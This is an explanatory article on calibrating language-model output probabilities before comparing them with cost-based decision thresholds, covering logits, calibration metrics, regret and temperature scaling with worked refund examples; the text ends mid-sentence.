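# Calibrating language-model probabilities before applying decision thresholds

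## What is a decision threshold, and what does it require of a probability?

Programs increasingly use language models to make small decisions, such as which department should handle a message, whether a contract contains a termination clause, or whether a customer should get a refund. The model returns an answer and a probability that the answer is right, and the program compares that probability with a preset number called the decision threshold. The program acts on the answer if the probability is above the threshold, and does nothing or hands the case to a person if it is below.

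The right threshold depends on the costs of mistakes. A mistaken refund on a phone case loses little money, so the program can act on a fairly uncertain answer. A mistaken bank transfer can lose much more, so the program should require a higher probability. Once someone has estimated the costs, a few lines of algebra give the threshold. This calculation assumes that answers with a probability of 0.9 are right nine times in ten. If they are right only seven times in ten, the program may act on answers it should have rejected, even though the threshold was calculated correctly. Statisticians call probabilities calibrated when they match the observed frequencies.

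### How a language model yields a probability

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a program can read the probability of an answer straight from there. It labels the options A, B, C and so on, ends the prompt just where the letter would come next, and looks up the probabilities of those letters. Some probability always goes to tokens that are not on the list, so the program divides by the total for the letters that are:

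pᵢ = P(ℓᵢ | x) / Σⱼ P(ℓⱼ | x)

Here x is the prompt and ℓᵢ is the letter of option i. *LightDecision-1* (2026), which presents a decision model for text and images, uses this readout for the general-purpose models in its comparison. If a model puts 0.45 on A, 0.15 on B and 0.40 on everything else, the reported probabilities are 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, and the 0.40 is not reported.

Options can also be words or phrases. The program then either multiplies the probabilities of each option's tokens or looks only at the first token where the options differ, a shortcut that *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) describes as standard. Either way, the probabilities can shift with the wording and order of the options. In models trained to follow instructions, they can even favor a different option from the one the model would have written out. *Typed Decision Models*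 (Tang and Zheng, 2026) traces this problem through the earlier literature.

Typed decision models spare the caller this work. The caller sends a document, a question and a list of options, and the model returns one probability per option without generating any text. TypeSafe released a commercial one, Jev, on 15 September 2026, and Tang and Zheng reviewed 28 papers that appeared over the next nine days. They found that the idea has a long history and that the special readout has not yet been shown to improve accuracy. The changes are mostly in the interface, though developers now also train for calibration as a goal in itself. *GLiDE* (2026), which describes another model of this kind, gives an example in which a parcel has arrived damaged, two photos are attached, and the question is what the support agent should do next. The desired output is 0.64 for a refund, 0.21 for a replacement,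 0.11 for escalation and 0.04 for asking the customer for more information.

A program can also prompt the model for an answer and a probability between 0 and 1, and the model might write "0.9". This works even when the provider hides the token probabilities. But the 0.9 is generated text like any other. Brom and Weigang (2026) point out in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* that neither training on next-token prediction nor later tuning on human preferences requires a model's probability for an answer to match how often that answer is right. This applies to both token probabilities and probabilities the model writes out.

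Confidence here means the reported probability of the answer the model chose, which is 0.64 for the damaged parcel. Brom and Weigang found three different quantities called "confidence" in just two systems, Jev and the open-weight model Laya. The first is the largest probability. The second rescales it so that a uniform guess over k options scores zero: (k × largest − 1) / (k − 1). The third is one minus the ratio of the distribution's entropy (a measure of how spread out it is) to the logarithm of k. For the damaged parcel, these are 0.64, 0.52 and 0.29. A threshold derived from costs applies to the largest probability, so comparing it with whichever field is labelled "confidence" may apply a much stricter rule than intended.

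### Logits, softmax and sigmoid

Before it has probabilities, a model has raw scores, the logits, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Logits of 2.77, 1.66, 1.01 and 0 would produce the four probabilities for the damaged parcel. Their exponentials are 16, 5.25, 2.75 and 1, which add up to 25, and 16/25 is 0.64. Adding the same amount to all four logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels. Dividing the logits by the same amount does change the probabilities. Halving them gives exponentials of 4, 2.29, 1.66 and 1, so the refund's probability falls to 0.45, though it still ranks first. Temperature scaling, the standard fix for miscalibrated models, divides all the logits by a single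 number in this way.

A yes/no question needs only one logit, and the softmax reduces to the sigmoid function, p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Its inverse is z = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to a logit of 0, 0.75 to 1.10, 0.9 to 2.20 and 0.99 to 4.60. Near 1, where high thresholds lie, small differences in probability correspond to large differences in the logit. For example, moving from 0.9 to 0.99 changes the logit more than moving from 0.5 to 0.9 does.

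### Calibration and how to measure it

The idea comes from weather forecasting. A forecaster who announces an 80% chance of rain is not wrong if the day stays dry, but over a long run of such days it should rain on about 80% of them. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, put the condition for a yes/no classifier f this way:

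P(Y = yes | f(X) = s) = s, for every s between 0 and 1

Among all cases assigned a probability s of "yes", a share s must turn out to be "yes". For questions with more options, a threshold on confidence requires the same of the chosen answer, a property Brom and Weigang call top-label calibration: P(answer is right | confidence = c) = c. A stricter definition requires the entire list of probabilities to match the frequencies, option by option. A system that only decides whether to trust the top answer does not need this stricter property.

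Calibration is a property of a group of answers. We can check whether answers given a probability of 0.8 are right 80% of the time, but not whether 0.8 was the correct probability for one particular parcel. To draw a reliability diagram, the usual way to show calibration, one sorts predictions into bins by reported probability and plots the observed frequency in each bin against the average reported probability. Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration. Silva Filho and colleagues draw such a diagram from 123 rain forecasts published in 1920. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts in the 40–49% bin, or 53%, so that point lies above the diagonal and those forecasts were too low.

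Language models often err the other way. The table shows results for a hypothetical model that answered 100 two-option questions. NLL (negative log-likelihood) is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct option.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.673 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.639 |
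| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.640 |
| All | 100 | 73 | 0.73 | 0.105 (weighted) | 0.646 |

The model is overconfident because its confidence exceeds its accuracy in the upper two groups. An underconfident model would have accuracies above its reported confidence. The weighted average of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.105, is the expected calibration error, or ECE. ECE is easy to interpret. Here it means that confidence is off by about ten points on average.

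NLL scores each answer separately. A right answer at 0.95 adds −ln 0.95, or 0.05, and a wrong one at the same probability adds −ln 0.05, or 3.00, so confident mistakes dominate the total. If the model had reported 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for the same three groups, its ECE would be zero and its NLL would be 0.568, compared with 0.693 for always reporting 0.5. Lowering the NLL further would require better information about which answers are wrong.

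NLL is a strictly proper score, so only reporting the true probabilities gives the best expected value. But it depends on both the model's calibration and its knowledge, and a value of 0.6 is hard to interpret by itself. ECE measures calibration alone, but it depends on the choice of bins and comes out too high when there are few answers per bin.

### Calibration is not ranking

Suppose two models each answer the same 100 questions and get 80 right. The first reports 0.8 for every answer. Its ECE is zero, but its probabilities are useless for deciding which answers to check because they are the same for right and wrong answers. The second reports 0.99 for its 80 right answers and 0.95 for its 20 wrong ones. Its ECE is 0.198 if each value has its own bin, or 0.182 with the customary 15 equal bins, which put both values in the same bin. A threshold of 0.97 would separate its right answers from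 its wrong ones, but nobody would arrive at that threshold from the costs, and a threshold of 0.9 would let all 20 mistakes through.

The second model ranks its answers well. Ranking is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The AUROC is 1 for the second model and 0.5, or chance, for the first. Brom and Weigang measured values between 0.80 and 0.96 for Jev and Laya. Changing the confidence values without changing their order leaves the AUROC the same, so a simple correction can fix a model that ranks well but reports inaccurate probabilities. Such a correction can't help a model that reports 0.8 for every answer, because it would still give right and wrong answers the same confidence.

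Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick (2024), in *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning*, make the same distinction under the names calibration and refinement, and note that the average loss under a proper score such as NLL splits exactly into a term for each. A decision threshold needs both, because refinement determines how much can be gained by treating cases differently, and calibration determines whether a threshold computed from costs is correct.

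### From costs to a threshold

Suppose the question is whether to act at all: block a payment, say, or send a warning. Let p be the probability that action is warranted, F the cost of acting when it is not (a false positive), and M the cost of failing to act when it is (a false negative). Correct decisions cost nothing. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and not acting has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is cheaper when (1 − p) × F < p × M, which rearranges to

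p > F / (F + M)

When false positives and false negatives are equally costly, the threshold is 0.5. In an example from Silva Filho and colleagues, a false positive costs four times as much as a false negative, so the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so they can be measured in dollars or in minutes.

Correct decisions can have costs and benefits too. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, wrote the general rule with a cost matrix, in which c₁₀ is the cost of predicting class 1 when the truth is class 0, and so on for the other three combinations. The threshold becomes

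p* = (c₁₀ − c₀₀) / (c₁₀ − c₀₀ + c₀₁ − c₁₁)

as long as a wrong prediction always costs more than a right one in the same situation. Elkan called these the "reasonableness" conditions. When one of them fails, one decision is best whatever the probability, and there is no threshold to find.

Much of the software built on language models faces a slightly different choice. The model has picked an answer, and the program must either act on it or send the case to a person. Let E be the cost of a wrong automatic action and R the cost of a review. Acting on an answer with confidence c has an expected cost of (1 − c) × E. A review costs R regardless. Acting is cheaper when (1 − c) × E < R, that is, when

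c > 1 − R / E

This follows from Elkan's formula. Let class 1 be "the answer is right" and let predicting class 1 mean acting on it. Then c₁₀, the cost of acting on a wrong answer, is E, c₁₁ is zero, and c₀₀ and c₀₁, the costs of sending a case to review, are both R. This gives p* = (E − R) / (E − R + R) = 1 − R/E. The reasonableness conditions reduce to 0 < R < E; if a review costs more than the mistake it might prevent, no case should be sent to review.

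Brom and Weigang prove that, with top-label calibration, this rule has the lowest expected cost of any rule that uses only the confidence. They trace the practice of abstaining at low confidence to Chow's reject rule of 1970, under which a classifier answers only if the most probable class is probable enough. The derivation assumes that the reviewer is always right. If reviewers make mistakes, R must also include the expected cost of those mistakes, which on hard cases may be much larger than the cost of the reviewer's time.

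Back to the damaged parcels. Say a review costs 1 unit and a wrong automatic action on an ordinary order costs 10. The threshold is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. On a cheap order a wrong action costs 4, and the threshold drops to 0.75. On an expensive one it costs 100, and the threshold rises to 0.99. Here is what happens if the model reports a confidence of 0.93 in each case:

| Order | Cost of a wrong action | Threshold | Threshold as a logit | Expected cost of acting at 0.93 | Decision |
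|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 4 | 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.28 | act |
| Ordinary | 10 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.70 | act |
| Expensive | 100 | 0.99 | 4.60 | 7.00 | review |

These are instance-wise thresholds: the program computes a separate one for each case from that case's costs. A uniform threshold of 0.9 would send cheap orders between 0.75 and 0.9 to a reviewer for no good reason. Worse, it would act on expensive orders between 0.9 and 0.99. At 0.95, for instance, acting on an expensive order has an expected cost of 5 units, to save a review that costs 1. (The refund at 0.64 from the earlier example would go to a person in all three cases.)

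All of these expected costs depend on the reported probability being the real one. *Beveridge* (2026), which presents a family of open-weight typed decision models, lists calibration among its requirements so that a threshold on confidence controls the error rate of automated decisions. If the model is calibrated, at least 90% of the decisions automated at a threshold of 0.9 are right, and usually more, because many of them have confidences well above 0.9.

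### Costs that differ from case to case

The idea that each case can have its own costs entered machine learning around 2001. Elkan noted that the entries of a cost matrix need not be constants and gave credit card fraud as the example. If the bank approves a transaction of x dollars, it loses x if the transaction is fraudulent and earns 2% of x if it is legitimate. Elkan valued the annoyance of refusing a legitimate customer at $20 and the benefit of refusing a fraudster at the same amount. The bank should therefore refuse a transaction when the probability of fraud is above (20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x). This threshold is about 40% for a $10 purchase but about 4% for a $1,000 purchase, so it can be rational to refuse a large transaction that is very probably legitimate.

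Probabl's tutorial *Cost-sensitive learning to optimize business metrics* works through the same problem on 284,807 real card transactions. It uses somewhat different costs and finds thresholds from about 0.33 for the smallest amounts down to about 0.02 for the largest. According to the tutorial, the formula assumes that the costs fit into such a matrix and that the classifier is well calibrated.

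In 2001 Elkan described research on costs of this kind as "only just beginning" and pointed to his work with Bianca Zadrozny. Their *Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities are Both Unknown* covers cases where a program has to estimate both the costs and the probabilities for each new example. In *One-Benefit Learning*, Zadrozny (2005) summarised how this work had replaced a fixed table of benefits with a function of the prediction, the truth and the individual example.

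The experiment most relevant to calibration is in a companion paper from the same year, Zadrozny and Elkan's *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers*. It uses data from a 1998 data-mining contest about a charity that writes to past donors. Each letter costs $0.68, so the charity should write to a person when their probability of donating exceeds 0.68 / y, where y is the number of dollars they are expected to give if they donate. The threshold is 13.6% for someone expected to give $5 and 3.4% for someone expected to give $20. Ranking people by their likelihood of donating is not enough to decide whom to write to, because a less likely donor may well give more.

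Zadrozny and Elkan trained their classifiers on 95,412 people, about 5% of whom had donated, and computed the profit from applying the rule to another 96,367. They estimated the expected gifts with the same simple regression throughout, so only the probabilities varied. One classifier, naive Bayes, treats every attribute of a person as independent evidence. Because attributes overlap, it counts some evidence more than once, and its probabilities end up too close to 0 or 1. To correct them, Zadrozny and Elkan sorted the training examples by score, split the list into ten bins of equal size, and replaced each score with the share of donors in its bin.

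| Source of the probabilities | Profit on the test set |
|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, uncorrected | $9,531 |
| A probability of 1 for everyone (write to all) | $10,560 |
| The overall donation rate, about 5%, for everyone | $12,252 |
| Naive Bayes after binning | $14,642 |
| Best decision-tree method | $14,741 |

Binning raised the profit by more than half without adding any information about the donors. If anything, it removed some, because it gives everyone in a bin the same probability. The uncorrected classifier ranked people very well, but the charity would have made more profit by ignoring it and writing to everybody.

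The middle row may be the most instructive. Giving each person the same 5% doesn't rank donors at all, but the number is calibrated, and the rule then selects anyone expected to give a little over $13 or more. This earned about $2,700 more than the well-ranked but badly calibrated scores. The result comes from one dataset with one split into training and test data, which, as the paper notes, makes it hard to judge statistical significance. On a second dataset, binning again improved the naive Bayes probabilities, but there were no cost figures from which to compute a profit. *Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize*, a later comparison by Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues on nine real-world datasets, had compatible findings. How a system turned predictions into decisions generally mattered more for costs than the objective used to train the classifier.

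Instance-wise thresholds require calibration along the whole probability scale, while an operator with one fixed threshold can compensate for a miscalibrated model by trial and error. If acting above a reported 0.97 gives the right balance of mistakes and reviews, it hardly matters that the 0.97 is really a 0.9. For the damaged parcels, the probabilities must be correct at 0.75, 0.9 and 0.99, and the next order may have a different threshold. Silva Filho and colleagues observe that one then has to calibrate only once, because a change in costs means recalculating the threshold without further tuning. Verma and colleagues state that with fully calibrated predictions, choosing the action with the lowest expected cost is optimal for any cost function, on average over the population. But when costs vary, that average can hide errors. If the model is overconfident on expensive orders and underconfident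 on cheap ones, the errors can cancel in the overall frequencies, and the program will still act too readily on the expensive orders, where a mistake costs 100.

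## Why do wrong probabilities produce wrong decisions around the threshold?

A miscalibrated probability often does no harm, because it changes the decision only when it and the true accuracy fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Suppose a program acts on every answer with a probability above 0.9 and sends the rest to a reviewer. If a model reports 0.99 for a group of answers of which 95% are right, the program acts on them, as it would have if the model had reported 0.95. But if only 85% of them are right, the program should have sent them to the reviewer, and it acts on them because the model reported 0.99.

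The program acts on an answer when its reported probability p is above the threshold τ. It should act when the true rate q, the share of right answers among all cases with that reported probability, is above τ. So the decision is wrong exactly when τ lies between p and q. In that case, the program acts when it should not if p is higher, and asks for an unnecessary review if q is higher.

### What a wrong decision costs

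Regret is the expected cost of the decision taken minus the expected cost of the best decision available. When the choice is between acting and asking for a review, acting costs (1 − q) × E on average, where E is the cost of a wrong action, and a review costs R. If the program acts when it should have asked, its regret is

(1 − q) × E − R = E × (1 − R/E − q) = E × (τ − q)

because the threshold τ is 1 − R/E. If it asks when it should have acted, the signs flip and the regret is E × (q − τ). So a wrong decision costs E times the distance from the true rate to the threshold, and a right one costs nothing extra.

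The reported probability affects whether the program makes a mistake, but not how much harm the mistake does. If the threshold is 0.9 and the true rate is 0.8, acting on a report of 0.91 does the same expected harm as acting on a report of 0.999.

*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves the same formula for any yes/no decision with a table of costs. For example, in a program that blocks payments, E becomes F + M, where F is the cost of a false positive and M is the cost of a false negative. The paper also shows that some regret can remain after calibration, because cases with the same reported probability can have different chances of being right.

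The formula implies that the most likely mistakes also cost the least. An ordinary order in the parcel example has a review cost of 1, an error cost of 10 and a threshold of 0.9. If the true rate is 0.89, a reported probability that is too high by little more than 0.01 causes a wrong decision, which costs 10 × 0.01, or 0.1 units. If the true rate is 0.6, the reported probability has to be too high by more than 0.3 to cause a wrong decision, which costs 3 units.

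Small distortions therefore do relatively little damage. Suppose the true rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and every reported probability is too high by d. A share d of the cases then falls on the wrong side of the threshold. The regret in these cases ranges from 0 to E × d and averages E × d / 2, so the regret per case over the whole population is E × d² / 2. For ordinary orders, doubling the error from 0.05 to 0.10 quadruples the regret from 0.0125 to 0.05 units per case.

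### A model whose logits are 2.5 times too large

Suppose the model answers a yes/no question about each parcel, such as whether the customer is owed a refund, and its logits are always 2.5 times too large. When it gives a probability of 0.95, its logit is 2.94. The correct logit is 2.94 / 2.5 = 1.18, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.76. On an ordinary order, acting on that answer has an expected cost of 2.35, while a review costs 1. The program acts, so its regret is 1.35.

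The same report of 0.95 does no harm on the other two kinds of order, because only the ordinary order has a threshold between 0.76 and 0.95. On a cheap order, where a wrong action costs 4 and the threshold is 0.75, acting costs 0.94, slightly less than a review. On an expensive order, where the threshold is 0.99, the program correctly requests a review.

We can find every report that leads to a wrong decision by starting from the threshold, a true rate of 0.9, which has a logit of 2.20. This model multiplies the logit by 2.5, giving 5.49, and reports 0.996. Every report between 0.90 and 0.996 therefore corresponds to a true rate below 0.9, and the program wrongly accepts these cases. The table gives this band for four thresholds, assuming that a review always costs 1.

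| Threshold | Cost of a wrong action | Reports wrongly accepted | True rates in this band | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | none | none | 0 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.75 to 0.940 | 0.61 to 0.75 | 0.57 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.90 to 0.996 | 0.71 to 0.90 | 1.93 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.99 to 0.99999 | 0.86 to 0.99 | 12.73 |

The band is empty at a threshold of 0.5 because multiplying a logit by a positive number never changes its sign. A model can therefore be badly overconfident without losing any accuracy on yes/no questions, since accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 the probability falls.

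At a threshold of 0.99, the band is only one percentage point wide, but it covers nearly everything the program would accept. Acting on an expensive order would make sense only if the model reported more than 0.99999. Within each band, regret is largest at the lower end, where the true rate is furthest below the threshold, and falls almost to zero at the upper end, where the true rate nearly reaches the threshold.

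Below 0.5, an overconfident model instead reports probabilities that are too low. In Elkan's credit card example, the bank should refuse a $1,000 purchase when the probability of fraud exceeds about 3.8%. If the fraud model's logits are 2.5 times too large, purchases with a reported probability just under 3.8% are actually fraudulent about 21% of the time. The bank approves them, and loses about $188 more per purchase on average than if it had refused.

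An underconfident model causes needless reviews. Suppose its logits are half as large as they should be, and it reports 0.80 for an ordinary order. The true rate is 0.94, so acting would have an expected cost of 0.59, but the program pays 1 for a review, and its regret is 0.41. The program makes the same mistake for every report between 0.75 and 0.90. Overconfidence is more dangerous when mistakes are much more expensive than reviews, because a needless review wastes at most the price of the review, while a wrong action can cost up to E − R more than a review, which is 9 units on an ordinary order and 99 on an expensive one.

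### One fixed cutoff or many thresholds

If every order were an ordinary one, the operator could leave the overconfident model's probabilities alone and raise the cutoff from 0.9 to 0.996. This would work because a higher reported probability still means a higher true rate, so some cutoff separates the cases worth acting on from the rest. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that such a cutoff removes all the regret due to miscalibration whenever the true rate never falls as the reported probability rises. The operator could find this cutoff by trial and error on labelled cases.

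A cutoff tuned in this way is only good for the model it was tuned on. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict the outcomes of a simulated robot's pushes. The robot carried out a push if the predicted probability of a hazard was below a cutoff. The team then trained the model further on comparisons, in which a judge picked the outcome closer to what had happened. This inflated the hazard probabilities, so with the old cutoff the robot rejected pushes it should have made. It lost 3.2 percentage points of utility per decision relative to using a model trained on the same comparisons with a more suitable objective. Choosing a new cutoff recovered the loss, but this required the true outcome frequencies, which the comparisons were meant to make unnecessary.

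Adjusting the cutoff to correct for miscalibration is harder when the threshold varies from order to order. The overconfident model needs a cutoff of 0.940 for cheap orders, 0.996 for ordinary ones and 0.99999 for expensive ones, and an order with some other value needs another cutoff. Working out the right cutoff for every possible cost amounts to calibrating the model. Plotted as a curve, these cutoffs map a threshold of 0.9 to a cutoff of 0.996. Read in reverse, the same curve maps a reported probability of 0.996 to a true rate of 0.9, which is what a calibration map does.

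Perez-Lebel and colleagues point out that even with a single threshold, finding the right cutoff and recalibrating both require an estimate of how the true rate depends on the reported probability. Recalibration still works if the true rate sometimes falls as the reported probability rises, but a single cutoff may then be unable to separate the good cases from the bad.

Calibration also makes better use of labelled data than tuning a separate cutoff for expensive orders. To tune that cutoff, the operator has to find where errors become rare enough, and the data may contain only a handful of errors in that range. In one of Brom and Weigang's tests, a cutoff tuned for a cost ratio of 100 to 1 did worse on new data than the threshold computed from the costs. The operator can fit a calibration map to all the orders at once, provided that a given reported probability corresponds to the same error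 rate on cheap and expensive orders. In the running example, the operator has to estimate only one number, the factor of 2.5.

Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) note in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that a single threshold requires calibration only at that point, as long as the cases above and below it are on the correct sides. A range of thresholds requires calibration across that range. If the parcel company's thresholds run from 0.75 to 0.99, correcting a report of 0.55 to 0.60 does not change any decision.

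Sometimes nobody knows the range of thresholds in advance. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of prostate cancer screening. Treatment can cause impotence and incontinence, and an untreated cancer may take 10 to 15 years to become life-threatening. Patients weigh these harms differently, so the same probability can justify treatment for one patient but not another. A clinic can give every patient a calibrated probability even though it cannot tune a cutoff to each patient's preferences.

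The same reasoning applies when there are more than two actions. *CATWAY* (2026) describes a robot controller that uses a language model's probabilities to decide whether to execute an instruction, ask a question or refuse. The controller calibrates the probabilities first, because calibrated probabilities can be used with any table of losses.

### Comparing ways to choose the threshold

*Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2011) examines how much a classifier's results depend on how its cutoff is chosen. It compares a naive Bayes model with a decision tree on one dataset. Naive Bayes ranked the cases better, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.67, but its probabilities were less accurate. The paper then averages the cost of mistakes over all possible cost ratios, from false positives having no cost to false negatives having no cost.

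| How the program picks its cutoff | Naive Bayes | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| The threshold computed from the costs | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| By rank: for a threshold of 0.9, act on the top 10% of cases | 0.188 | 0.248 |
| The best cutoff for each cost ratio, chosen with hindsight | 0.095 | 0.209 |

With thresholds computed from the costs, the decision tree looks clearly better than naive Bayes, but with the best possible cutoffs, naive Bayes has less than half the tree's cost. Its scores contain more information, which is lost with the cost-based thresholds because applying them assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prove that for a perfectly calibrated model, the best cutoff is always the threshold computed from the costs, so the second and fourth rows would be equal. The gap between these rows is the added cost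 due to miscalibration, which is 0.233 for naive Bayes and 0.022 for the tree.

The fourth row is too optimistic for practical use, because it assumes that cutoffs chosen on one set of cases will be just as good on the next. Choosing by rank is more realistic, since it doesn't need accurate probabilities. It helped naive Bayes a great deal and made the tree slightly worse. But it fixes in advance the share of cases to act on, even if far more or far fewer warrant action. When the two classes are equally common, its average cost is at least 1/12 even if the model ranks every case perfectly.

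A fixed cutoff is enough if the operator knows the costs before deployment and they stay the same. If the costs become known case by case, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues recommend computing thresholds from them, provided the model's probabilities are reliable or have been calibrated.

The figures in the second row are also the two models' Brier scores, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"). The Brier score measures the average cost of decisions when all cost ratios are equally likely. NLL has a similar interpretation, as Flores, Schiff and colleagues explain, but it weights each threshold c by 1 / (c × (1 − c)), so a threshold of 0.99 gets about 25 times the weight of 0.5. A model with a low NLL therefore has to do well at the extreme thresholds, where wrong actions on expensive orders occur.

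### Why a low average error is not enough

ECE averages over all answers, so it can be low even when the error at the threshold in use is large. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and is perfectly calibrated on 950 of them. It reports 0.92 for the other 50, of which only 31 are right. Its ECE is 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015, which looks excellent. But on ordinary orders the program acts on all 50, at an expected cost of 3.8 each, when a review would have cost 1, so the total regret is 140 units. Another model might report 0.6 for every answer and be right 80% of the time. Its ECE is much higher, at 0.20, but it causes no regret at a threshold of 0.9 because 0.6 and 0.8 are both below the threshold.

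Binning can also hide errors. With 15 equal-width bins, the top one runs from about 0.933 to 1. Half the answers in it might have a reported probability of 0.94 and be right 98% of the time, while the other half have a reported probability of 0.995 and are right 95.5% of the time. Average confidence and average accuracy would both be 0.9675, so the bin would add nothing to the ECE. On expensive orders, though, the program would act on the answers at 0.995, at an expected cost of 4.5 each instead of 1.

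ECE does set an upper limit on the loss from wrong decisions. A decision is wrong only if the threshold lies between the reported probability and the true rate, so the threshold can't be further from the true rate than the reported probability is. If all cases have the same costs, the average regret is at most E × ECE, provided that ECE is computed for each reported value and not in bins. With an ECE of 0.05 and expensive orders, the limit is 5 units per order, which is little reassurance when reviewing every order would cost 1 unit per order. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) likewise calls ECE only a loose upper bound on the loss from bad decisions.

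Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested how well ECE predicts the benefit of recalibration. They used isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never decreases, to recalibrate six pretrained language classifiers on 14 hate-speech datasets, and tested 11 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99. ECE and three other measures of calibration error were very poor predictors of how much decisions improved. An estimate based on the regret formula, which takes the threshold into account, explained 88% of the variation in that improvement.

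A limit on the largest error, when one is available, is easier to use than an average error. If no reported probability is off by more than 0.03, a program with a threshold of 0.9 can safely act above 0.93 and ask for a review below 0.87. Only reported probabilities between these values can lead to a wrong decision. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Rothblum and Yona on minimizing worst-case regret under this kind of guarantee.

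### Calibration decision loss

A company that publishes a model does not know how its customers will use it, so it cannot check the thresholds that matter to them. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, proposed a measure for this situation. For each decision problem, they calculate how much replacing each reported probability with its true rate would raise the average payoff. The calibration decision loss (CDL) is the largest such gain over all decision problems with payoffs between 0 and 1 and any number of possible actions.

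In their example, a weather forecaster announces a 40% chance of rain on half of the days and 60% on the other half. It rains on 20% of the days with a 40% forecast and 80% of the days with a 60% forecast. The ECE is 0.2, but someone who takes an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not loses nothing, because correcting the forecasts would not change any of their decisions. Someone with a threshold of 0.7 would wrongly leave the umbrella at home on days with a 60% forecast, because the true rate of 80% is above their threshold. CDL measures the loss for the person whom the forecasts hurt most, so it is above zero here. It is zero only if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

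In a survey, Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, set out how the two measures are related:

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE

An ECE of 0.05 is thus compatible with a CDL anywhere from 0.0025 to 0.10, and their examples come close to both ends. In the example near the upper end, a model always reports 0.5 when the true rate is 0.55. Someone who earns 1 for each correct guess, and guesses "no" at 0.5, gets 0.45 on average instead of 0.55. Every case is decided wrongly at the same threshold, so the loss is 0.10. In the example near the lower end, the reports are spread evenly from 0.05 to 1, and each is 0.05 too high. Any given threshold now produces wrong decisions in only a few cases, most of which lose little, and the CDL is at most 0.0026. This is the same effect as in the calculation with d² above. The harm a given ECE can do depends largely on how many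 cases lie near a single threshold.

Gopalan and Hu note, however, that CDL takes a lot of data to estimate and can jump when the probabilities barely change. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of case, one always "yes" and the other always "no", and a model reports 0.5 for both. The model is perfectly calibrated, so its CDL is zero. If it instead reports 0.501 for the "yes" cases and 0.499 for the "no" cases, the reports are enough to separate the two kinds completely. Someone with a threshold of 0.502 would still treat them alike, so the CDL rises to about 0.5.

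An operator who knows the costs only needs to consider its own decision problem. The parcel company can estimate the true rate at each confidence level from labelled cases, apply the regret formula to its own orders and thresholds, and average the results. Hu and Wu call the loss for one particular decision problem the calibration fixed decision loss. It can be zero for a company with a single threshold and substantial for another that uses the same model with different costs.

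## How does temperature scaling work?

The overconfident model in the parcel example had logits that were 2.5 times too large, so dividing them by 2.5 would have corrected every probability it reported. With a real model, nobody knows the right divisor in advance. Temperature scaling estimates it from labelled cases:

1. Collect a calibration set: labelled cases that played no part in training the model and resemble the ones it will handle in use.
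2. Run the model on each case with the same prompt and options as in production, and save the logits of all the options together with the correct answer.
3. Find the positive number T that, when it divides all the logits, gives the lowest average NLL on these cases.
4. Freeze T. For each new case, divide the logits by T, convert them to probabilities, and compare those with the threshold.

Temperature scaling does not change the model. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which popularised the method for neural networks, assumes that the calibration cases come from the same distribution as the later ones. Training data is unsuitable for calibration. scikit-learn's guide *Probability calibration* explains that a model performs better on examples it has trained on, so a correction fitted to them leaves the probabilities too close to 0 and 1.

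### The formula

With several options, the corrected probabilities are

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

and for a yes/no question with a single logit,

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z / T))

Setting T to 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A T above 1 makes them less extreme, and as T grows, they all approach 1/k for k options. A T below 1 makes them more extreme, and as T approaches zero, the top option's probability approaches 1. The name comes from statistical physics, where the same formula gives the probability that a system at temperature T is in a state with energy −zᵢ.

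The program doesn't need the original logits, because the logarithms of the probabilities work just as well. The logarithm of a softmax probability is the option's logit minus a constant that is the same for every option, and the softmax cancels such constants whatever T is. The corrected probabilities can therefore be written as
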